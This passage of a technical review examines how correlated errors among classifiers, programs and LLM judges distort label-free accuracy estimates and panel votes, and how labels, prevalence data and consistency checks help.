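The method assumes that the surviving trios are nearly independent. To make this more likely, Corrada-Emmanuel trained the members of each trio on different examples and different features. A second filter rejected trios whose estimates were too far from a surface that must contain the true accuracies, however correlated the members are. The best surviving estimates were within about 1% of the truth. Trios further from the surface tended to be more correlated, but Corrada-Emmanuel calls this trend "suggestive but not conclusive".

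However, all four trios in the four-member example pass the first filter, even though their estimates conflict.

| Trio | Copies | Good members |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies and member 3 | 100%, 100% | 58% |
| Both copies and member 4 | 100%, 100% | 58% |
| Copy 1 and both good members | 60% | 90%, 90% |
| Copy 2 and both good members | 60% | 90%, 90% |

The conflict proves that the errors aren't independent. But taking each member's most frequent estimate would give 100% for the copies and 90% for the good members, which is wrong under both explanations of the data.

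In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues conjecture that if all four trios give the same estimates, the members' errors are uncorrelated. The trick questions from the last section disprove this, because every trio of ordinary members gives the same estimates even though the members share errors.

Agreement between trios can be a useful sign when the members are unlikely to share a misleading cue. On the artificial Twonorm data, four classifiers had almost uncorrelated errors, and their estimates differed by only about 1%. On a set of spam emails, the estimates were good for the label with nearly uncorrelated errors and inconsistent for the other label. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues say they chose the runs closest to independence, so these results don't show how often the method works.

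Corrada-Emmanuel also describes "blind spots", where even a slight correlation between members can badly distort the estimates. The distortion is inversely proportional to the difference between a member's accuracy on a label and how often it gives that label overall. For the yes label, this difference equals the share of items whose true label is no, multiplied by the member's reliability θ, which is based on balanced accuracy. Blind spots therefore occur when a member is close to guessing. A filter that tests only for independence may keep such a member, because a guesser's errors are unrelated to those of other members.

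### Separating quality from shared preferences

All the language-model judges on a panel may share a bias, such as a preference for long responses. No way of grouping the judges can isolate a bias that affects all of them.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows how much an aggregator can lose by ignoring dependence between judges' errors. In one example, each judge says yes to half of the true yes items and half of the true no items, so no judge alone does better than chance. But the judges tend to vote together on true yes items, either all for yes or all for no, and split about evenly on true no items. In a large panel, the size of the majority therefore reveals the label almost perfectly, while a method that assumes independent errors gets no information about the label from the votes.

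They also prove that the independent-error method can keep making a fixed share of errors no matter how many judges there are, even if each judge beats chance. But using the better rule requires knowing how the judges behave on each label. In the first example, unlabelled votes would be enough to separate the items into two kinds, but not to tell which kind is truly yes.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared preferences without labels. Their method for numerical scores has four steps.

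1. Calculate how strongly each pair of judges' scores is related after accounting for all the other judges.
2. Split these relationships into direct links between a few judges and the effects of a few hidden factors that influence many of them.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality and treat the others as biases.
4. Weight the judges according to their relationship with the quality factor.

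The third step is to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes more shared variation than any bias does. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will identify length as quality. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly. The second option wouldn't help if all the judges liked long responses equally.

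With 11 to 20 small language models as judges, CARE had the lowest average error on each of six datasets with numerical ratings. The headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error on one dataset compared with majority voting. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, the reduction ranged from 3% to 25%.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no judgments and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups whose errors are independent once quality and a shared bias are accounted for, then estimates the effects of quality and the bias from the groups' joint answers. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on six further tasks, along with that of majority voting and the best of the seven alternatives tested (majority voting is one of the seven).

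| Task | Majority vote | Best alternative | CARE for scores | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences (Chatbot-Arena) | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better response (PKU) | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Safer response (PKU) | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred response (SHP) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
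| Preferred summary (Summarize) | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on every task and the best alternative on all but one. The version for scores did worse than majority voting on three tasks, and on SHP it was barely better than chance. This may be because its strongest factor there wasn't quality, but an observer without labels couldn't have checked this.

The hidden factors can suggest which biases to look for. In ratings of conference peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. CARE was also less sensitive to superficial changes than the alternatives. Adding a fake citation to a response changed CARE's combined score by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for a plain average of the judges' scores.

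## How correlated the errors of real models are

With an answer key, we can measure how often the members of real ensembles err together, and so how far they depart from the independence that most label-free estimators assume. The first large study of this kind used computer programs instead of classifiers.

### Separately written programs

Engineers sometimes protect a critical system by running several programs, written by different people to the same specification, and acting on the majority output. The case for this practice, known as N-version programming, depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at a university in Virginia and another in California.

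Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

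Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of them. Program 20 failed only 936 times in a million, so if the two programs failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. Their error correlation is 0.59.

Some of the students had the same misconceptions. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson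 accuse them of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

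Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, averaged over all 17,296 possible trios. About two thirds of the trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times.

### Why raw agreement misleads

An agreement rate depends mostly on accuracy. If two members are each 90% accurate on questions with four options and err independently, they agree on 81% of the questions because both are usually right. Two independent members with 60% accuracy agree on only 41%.

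Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement for a pair is how often two members with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent and their wrong answers were random. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ and K options, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1). Here is how two pairs compare on four-option questions.

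| Accuracy of both members | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 70% | 41% | 0.49 |

The second pair agrees less often than the first, but its errors overlap far more. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. CAPA equals the error correlation ρ when only the chosen answers are available, the questions have two options, and both members have the same error rate.

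Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They take the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the two wrong answers match. This is one of the two factors that determine how often members share an error:

P(same wrong answer) = P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong).

How often two members give the same wrong answer depends on how often both are wrong, which depends on the error correlation ρ, and on how often their answers match when both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues measure. Suppose two members each get 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of the questions if ρ is 0 and on 2.2% if ρ is 0.3. A high figure on Kim and colleagues' measure therefore doesn't mean that shared errors are common.

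None of the three measures can be calculated without labels. CAPA and the measure from Kim and colleagues also both use random choice among the wrong options as their baseline. If one wrong option is especially tempting, agreement will exceed that baseline even between members with nothing in common.

### How often wrong models agree

Kim and colleagues took their answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

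| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers that match | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed at a rate above the random level. In the most surprising case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

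More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, the predicted match rate is about 13 percentage points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only two points higher when they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, sharing a company adds nearly seven, and sharing a base architecture adds nearly eight.

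Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Sometimes every model tested gives the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about eight of them would have picked the most popular one. In fact, all 37 picked the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. The answer key could be wrong on such questions.

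These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues don't report what their 87% figure would be by chance. It may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, random choice among three wrong options would give 67% on questions where only two models fail. The 87% shows strong overlap, but it isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%.

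Such overlap distorts the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one strong model as the judge and scored the other models by whether they matched its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because errors they shared with it counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which a judge model reversed the ranking of two other models. Both models answered the same questions, first as multiple choice and then as free text. On multiple choice, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. But when Qwen2.5-72B judged the free-text answers without an answer key, it accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and only 67% of Llama's. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

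### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli) measured how much these overlaps weaken a panel. The nine judges came from seven model families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They answered 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. One hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

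On MNLI, each judge was right on 64% to 72% of the items. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 uncorrelated ones. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6.

Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges to find out how accurate it would be. Each simulated judge gave each answer at the rate estimated for the real judge on items with the same true label and level of human disagreement (low, medium or high). The table also includes RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

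| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
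| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Replacing the majority vote with Dawid and Skene's method or with votes weighted by accuracy hardly helped, even though the accuracy weights came from labelled items. The best result for either was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid and Skene's method closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy predicted for independent errors. A third method, which also accounts for the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

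The judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and right on 90.9% of them. On the remaining 9.1% they all gave the same wrong answer, which independent judges would almost never do. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers barely affected the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

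Correlations this large also make the estimates of individual members' accuracy much too high. The judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%. On yes-or-no questions, members with that accuracy and an error correlation of 0.391 would agree on about 73% of the items. The three-member formula would then estimate each member's accuracy at 84%. If members were required to be 80% accurate, all of them would appear to pass even though none met the requirement.

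### Disputed labels and hard items

Some of the measured correlation could come from errors in the answer key. Suppose that two judges each get 90% of yes-or-no items right and err independently, but the key is wrong on a random 10% of the items. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 18% of the items, and both appear to be wrong on 9%. The errors in the key alone produce a correlation of 0.39, the same as in Kohli's MNLI results.

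At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these were in the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the answer used as the key, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable answers.

The correlation remains high when the labels are clear. On the 179 items with broad human agreement, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. The correlation is even higher on RewardBench, which has fixed labels, than on MNLI, although fixed labels can also be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between models' direct answers was 0.28 on a dataset of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors and 0.24 on their dataset with the least reliable labels. Disputed labels therefore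 probably inflate Kohli's figure somewhat, but they don't account for most of it.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's. For models from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. However, noise in the human ratings appears in every model's error and so adds to the correlation, as Afrin and Shihab showed for a reference judge.

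Errors may also be correlated because some items are harder than others. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves the effect of difficulty, as far as human disagreement measures it, and removes other links between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

A comparison with human panels supports the same conclusion. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item. These panels had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, which implies a correlation of only 0.08. Neither comparison accounts for items that are hard for models but easy for people.

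Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark were of this kind. A few depended on a document the models had not received, and one concerned a ruling that may have been too recent to be in their training data. Another was defective, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

If the judges' errors appear correlated because the answer key is wrong, their real errors may be independent, and accuracy estimates based on agreement may be better than they look. If the errors are correlated because the items are hard, they are real and distort the estimates just as a common bias would.

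### Mixing model families

A natural remedy is to choose members from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and for false ones, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

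With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With logistic probes, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

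This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. The next table leaves them out and divides the joint errors into the part expected from the error rates alone and the part that the correlation adds.

| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | Expected from error rates | Added by correlation | Both accept a false claim |
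|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Correlation adds about half of the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. Mixing model families reduces only that half, by about one percentage point at most. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, even the reduction in correlation was no longer statistically significant. The rate of joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Users would therefore do better to measure particular pairs on labelled data than to choose models by developer.

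Kohli's results are similar. Judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

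In the Colombian benchmark, too, models of similar ability tended to give more similar answers than models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Models from different developers can also share a simple bias. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily advice on 24 US stocks. When all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all advised buying at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models counted as only 1.03 effective votes. This is an extreme case, because models that nearly always give the same answer must nearly always be right or wrong together.

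### When diverse panels help

Some evidence favours diverse panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families beat a single large judge across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias towards its own families' answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

Verga and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Kohli's, because a panel can beat a large outside judge without beating its own best member. Kohli says Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but their own summary refers to a single large judge.

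The choice of comparison also changes the verdict on the other panels. The averages below follow from the published accuracies of the individual models.

| Panel | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges on MNLI | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In both panels, the majority vote was clearly more accurate than the average member. On Colombian law, it also beat 11 of the 15 models. An observer without labels doesn't know which member is best, and choosing one at random would give the average accuracy. The majority vote is therefore an improvement for that observer, even though it is far less accurate than a vote among independent members would be.

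Manrique and colleagues stress that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This figure is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

Scoring members against the majority's answers would still penalise the best one. On at least 6.2% of the Colombian questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right and the majority was wrong.

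## Extra information that settles what agreement leaves open

The most direct way to settle what agreement leaves open is to label a few items. The number of labels needed depends on the question and on which items the observer labels.

### Labels that fix the signs

Because of the label swap, agreement alone can't distinguish a member with 80% accuracy from one with 20%. Suppose the observer labels eleven random items and settles on 80% if the member gets at least six of them right. A member with 80% accuracy fails this test if it gets six or more wrong, which has a probability of

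462 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁵ + 330 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8⁴ + 165 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8³ + … ≈ 1.2%.

By symmetry, a member with 20% accuracy passes as rarely as one with 80% accuracy fails. The same eleven labels settle which members of the panel are better than chance, because swapping the labels reverses every member at once. Testing a strong member takes fewer labels, since telling 60% accuracy from 40% with the same confidence takes about 130. Under the independent-error model, the observer can choose which member to test by using agreement rates to work out how far each member's accuracy is from 50%.

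Which items are labeled can matter more than how many. In the four-member example with two equally good explanations, one label on an item where the two pairs disagree is nearly enough to tell which explanation is right, because the copies are wrong on 98% of those items under one explanation and on none of them under the other.

### Labels on the items where members agree

When items have two possible answers, two members' error rates add up to d + 2e₁₂, where d is the share of items on which they disagree and e₁₂ is the share on which both are wrong. An observer can measure d without labels. Labels on disputed items show which member is wrong on each, but only labels on agreed items reveal e₁₂. An observer who labels only disputed items will therefore learn which member is better but may still overrate both.

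Suppose 9% of a panel's unanimous answers are wrong, about the rate in Kohli's nine-judge panel. The chance of finding no error in n random checks of unanimous answers is 0.91ⁿ. This is 5.4% for 31 checks and 4.9% for 32, so a 95% chance of finding at least one shared error takes 32 checks, or more if errors are rarer.

| Unanimous answers that are wrong | Checks needed to find one with 95% probability |
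|---|---|
| 9% | 32 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If none of the 32 checks finds an error, the observer can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 9%. Measuring a 9% error rate to within three percentage points takes about 350 checks.

An observer who only wants to find shared errors can start with the answers that the members were least sure of. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two models' probes both accepted by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the least confident tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. At those rates, an observer would need to check 12 claims from the least confident tenth to have a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with 28 claims drawn from the whole set. This method requires access to the models' internal activity, and it can't be used to estimate how common shared errors are, because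 the sample isn't random.

### How far a judge can stretch the labels

Labels are expensive, so observers often supplement them with another model's judgments. Prediction-powered inference is a method for doing this without carrying over that model's bias.

1. Have the judge mark the member's answers to all items as right or wrong.
2. Label a random subset of the items and find the member's true score on it.
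3. Calculate how far the judge's average score on this subset is from the true one.
4. Correct the judge's average score on the remaining items by this difference.

The correction relies on the small labelled subset, so it has its own sampling error. A refined version weights the judge's verdicts by how well they track the true scores. With unlimited verdicts, it reduces the number of labels needed from n to n(1 − R²), where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores.

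*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the member it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 two-way questions on which the member and the judge are each wrong 100 times.

| Member's errors that the judge repeats | R² | What 100 labels are worth with the judge's help |
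|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 180 labels |
| 10 (independent errors) | 0.39 | 164 labels |
| 50 | 0.20 | 125 labels |
| 100 | 0 | 100 labels |

Even in the first row, the judge marks 200 answers as wrong, and half of them are actually correct. As both become more accurate, the value approaches but never exceeds 200 labels. Shared errors reduce the gain further. In the last row, the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts add nothing to the labels.

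In tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Labels are still needed even when a judge agrees closely with the true scores. If the two agree on 85% of the answers, the judge may still overstate or understate a member's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, so its ranking of two members is guaranteed to be correct only if they differ by more than 30 points. Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the ranking is completely reversed. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and several members are right wherever the judge is right and also on some of the questions it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer then lowers a member's score, so the best member gets the lowest score.

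Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how many human ratings a study needs alongside a given number of model ratings. To match the precision of 200 human ratings alone when R² is 0.7, a study needs 65 human ratings with 2,000 model ratings, or about 92 with 400. It needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings, however many model ratings it adds. When the model predicts human ratings well on some kinds of items and badly on others, putting more of the human ratings on the kinds it predicts badly saves up to 13%.

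But the observer needs labels to estimate R². *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an R² of at least 0.4, at which the labels are as useful as a set about 1.5 times as large. It also warns against reading much into perfect agreement on a sample of 30.

Adding judges is a poor substitute for adding labels. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the answers of 32 models with the distribution of human answers to the same items. On three language tasks, the panel reproduced that distribution about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than four people.

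### Many biased judges and a few hundred labels

Ratings from judges with the wrong priorities can still be useful when combined with a few human labels. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses judges' ratings to estimate ten numbers for each evaluated model, which represent its different skills, and ten for each prompt, which represent how much it demands of each skill. It then uses human labels to estimate how much people value each skill. The first step needs many ratings but no human labels, and the second has so few unknowns that a small number of labels is enough.

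They tested the method in a simulation with ten models, 100 prompts, 20 judges and either 100 or 400 human labels. All the judges in a panel departed from human priorities to the same degree, which varied between panels from full alignment to complete opposition. The simulation also varied how much the judges differed from one another.

Diverse panels did as well as a comparison panel of unrelated judges, even when their priorities were wholly unrelated or exactly opposite to the human ones. Panels of near-copies did worse if their priorities were partly or wholly unrelated to the human ones. In the worst case, with 400 labels, their error was about twice that of the comparison panel. Near-copies with exactly opposite priorities did no harm, because the labels show that their ratings need reversing.

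A diverse panel's ratings reflect all ten skills, so labels are needed only to find the right combination. Near-copies all reflect the same combination, and if people care about a different one, labels can't recover the rest. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend adding judges with different criteria in that case. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes, so real judges may be harder to correct. On real ratings of language models, about 280 human labels were enough to separate some of the models within individual task categories.

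### Claims and their complements

Asking each member about a claim and its complement can expose errors without any labels. For example, a member might separately judge the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a member that accepts both or rejects both is wrong about one of them. If it does this on 20% of the pairs, it is wrong on at least 10% of the claims. Unlike a disagreement between two members, a contradiction always shows which member is wrong.

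Two members' rate of shared error is at least the share of pairs on which both accept both claims. Gorbett and colleagues call this share the consistency floor. In their example, two members judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The rate of shared error is 10%, but without labels an observer can prove only that it is at least 6%.

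On the other four pairs, the members make a consistent mistake, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can expose such a mistake. Suppose both members accept claim X and reject its complement Y. They are both right if X is true and both wrong if Y is true. Swapping the true and false labels on this one pair leaves the verdicts unchanged, and the answers to other pairs don't rule out either labelling.

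The same argument shows that the floor can't be raised. On every pair where the members don't both accept both claims, the answer key can be chosen so that they share no error. Some possible key therefore makes the rate of shared error equal to the floor.

How much the floor proves depends on how often the members contradict themselves. The models tend to say yes, which makes double acceptances common. To remove this bias, Gorbett and colleagues raised each model's threshold for a yes until the model accepted claims as often as a probe of its internal activity did. The table shows the fraction of shared errors that the floor proved. The ranges reflect two kinds of probe.

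| Dataset | Models' answers | Answers without yes-bias | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (Geometry of Truth) | 98% | 78% | 48–77% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 71% | 30–32% | 21–39% |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 74% | 33–36% | 5–37% |
| Whether a film review is positive (IMDB) | 85% | 37–45% | 34–37% |

With the yes-bias removed, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. The 5% figure is for probes that rarely contradicted themselves because they had learned from both claims of each pair. In 73% of their shared errors, both probes made the same consistent mistake. A low floor is therefore not evidence that shared errors are rare, and the floor is least informative for the most consistent members.

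The method doubles the number of questions and needs valid pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two members that correctly accept both will appear to share an error. Only the dataset of simple facts came with real negations. For the other datasets, Gorbett and colleagues built the pairs from templates or from the datasets' own categories.

### Known prevalence

An observer may know from another source, such as health statistics, what share of the items are truly yes. A member's yes rate can't differ from that true share by more than its error rate. If 30% of the items are truly yes and a member labels 55% of them yes, its error rate is at least 25%, regardless of the other members' answers.

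If the member is equally accurate on both labels, its yes rate y and the true share p determine its accuracy exactly:

accuracy = (y + p − 1)/(2p − 1).

If the share of yes items, p, is known to be 0.3, a member that says yes to 38% of the items has an accuracy of (0.38 + 0.3 − 1)/(0.6 − 1) = 80%. The formula uses no agreement rates, so shared errors can't distort it. Knowing p also rules out the label swap, which would change the share of yes items from 30% to 70%. But the formula fails when p is 50%, and it can be far off for biased members. A member that is right on 90% of the yes items and 60% of the no items is 69% accurate, but the formula gives 37.5%.

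Without the assumption of equal accuracy, knowing the prevalence isn't enough to determine two members' error rates. It reduces the unknowns from five to four, but the members' joint answers give only three equations. For three members with independent errors, knowing the prevalence leaves six unknowns and seven equations, so the extra equation can be used to test the independence assumption.

### Two populations

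Two members can be enough if they answer items from two populations with different shares of true yes items. Hui and Walter introduced this method in 1980 for diagnostic tests. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out its three assumptions. The prevalence differs between the populations, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors are independent given the animal's true condition. If members 1 and 2 are right on shares s₁ and s₂ of the true yes items and t₁ and t₂ of the true no items, then in a population where a share p is truly yes,

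P(both say yes) = p s₁s₂ + (1 − p)(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂).

As before, two members' joint answers give three equations per population.

| Populations | Unknown accuracies | Unknown prevalences | Equations | Equations left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

With two populations, no information is left over to check the assumptions. The observer also can't rule out the label swap unless they know which population has more true yes items.

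One part of the result holds even if members share errors. If each member is equally accurate in both populations, its yes rate changes by θ times the difference in prevalence, where θ is based on balanced accuracy, so these changes rank the members. For example, the three-member formula wrongly ranked the two copies with 60% accuracy above the good member with 90%. Between a population with 20% true yes items and one with 60%, each copy's yes rate rises 8 points, from 44% to 52%, while the good member's rises 32 points, from 26% to 58%. Ranking by these increases correctly puts the good member first, with a θ four times that of each copy.

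The ranking assumes that each member is equally accurate in both populations. Suppose the copies' accuracy on true no items falls from 60% to 40% in the second population. Their yes rate then rises by 16 points instead of 8, so the drop in accuracy makes them look twice as reliable.

Veterinary studies show how hard the assumptions are to meet. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of blood tests for the bacterial disease brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, notes that other infections can trigger the same tests and may be more common in some populations than in others. The study also had to allow for correlated errors. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, researchers planned to treat live animals and animals at slaughterhouses as two populations. The two groups had similar disease rates, so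 the researchers combined them and relied on earlier knowledge of one test's accuracy instead. The same problems can arise with ensembles, since a batch with more true yes items than another may also be harder.

### A trusted member

A single member of known accuracy can correct the estimates if its errors are independent of the others'. Suppose an earlier labelled test showed that the good member in the last example is 90% accurate. Each copy agrees with it on 58% of the items. Since the agreement rate is (1 + 0.8θ)/2, each copy's θ is 0.2, which gives the correct accuracy of 60%. The calculation doesn't use the agreement between the copies, so their shared errors don't affect the result.

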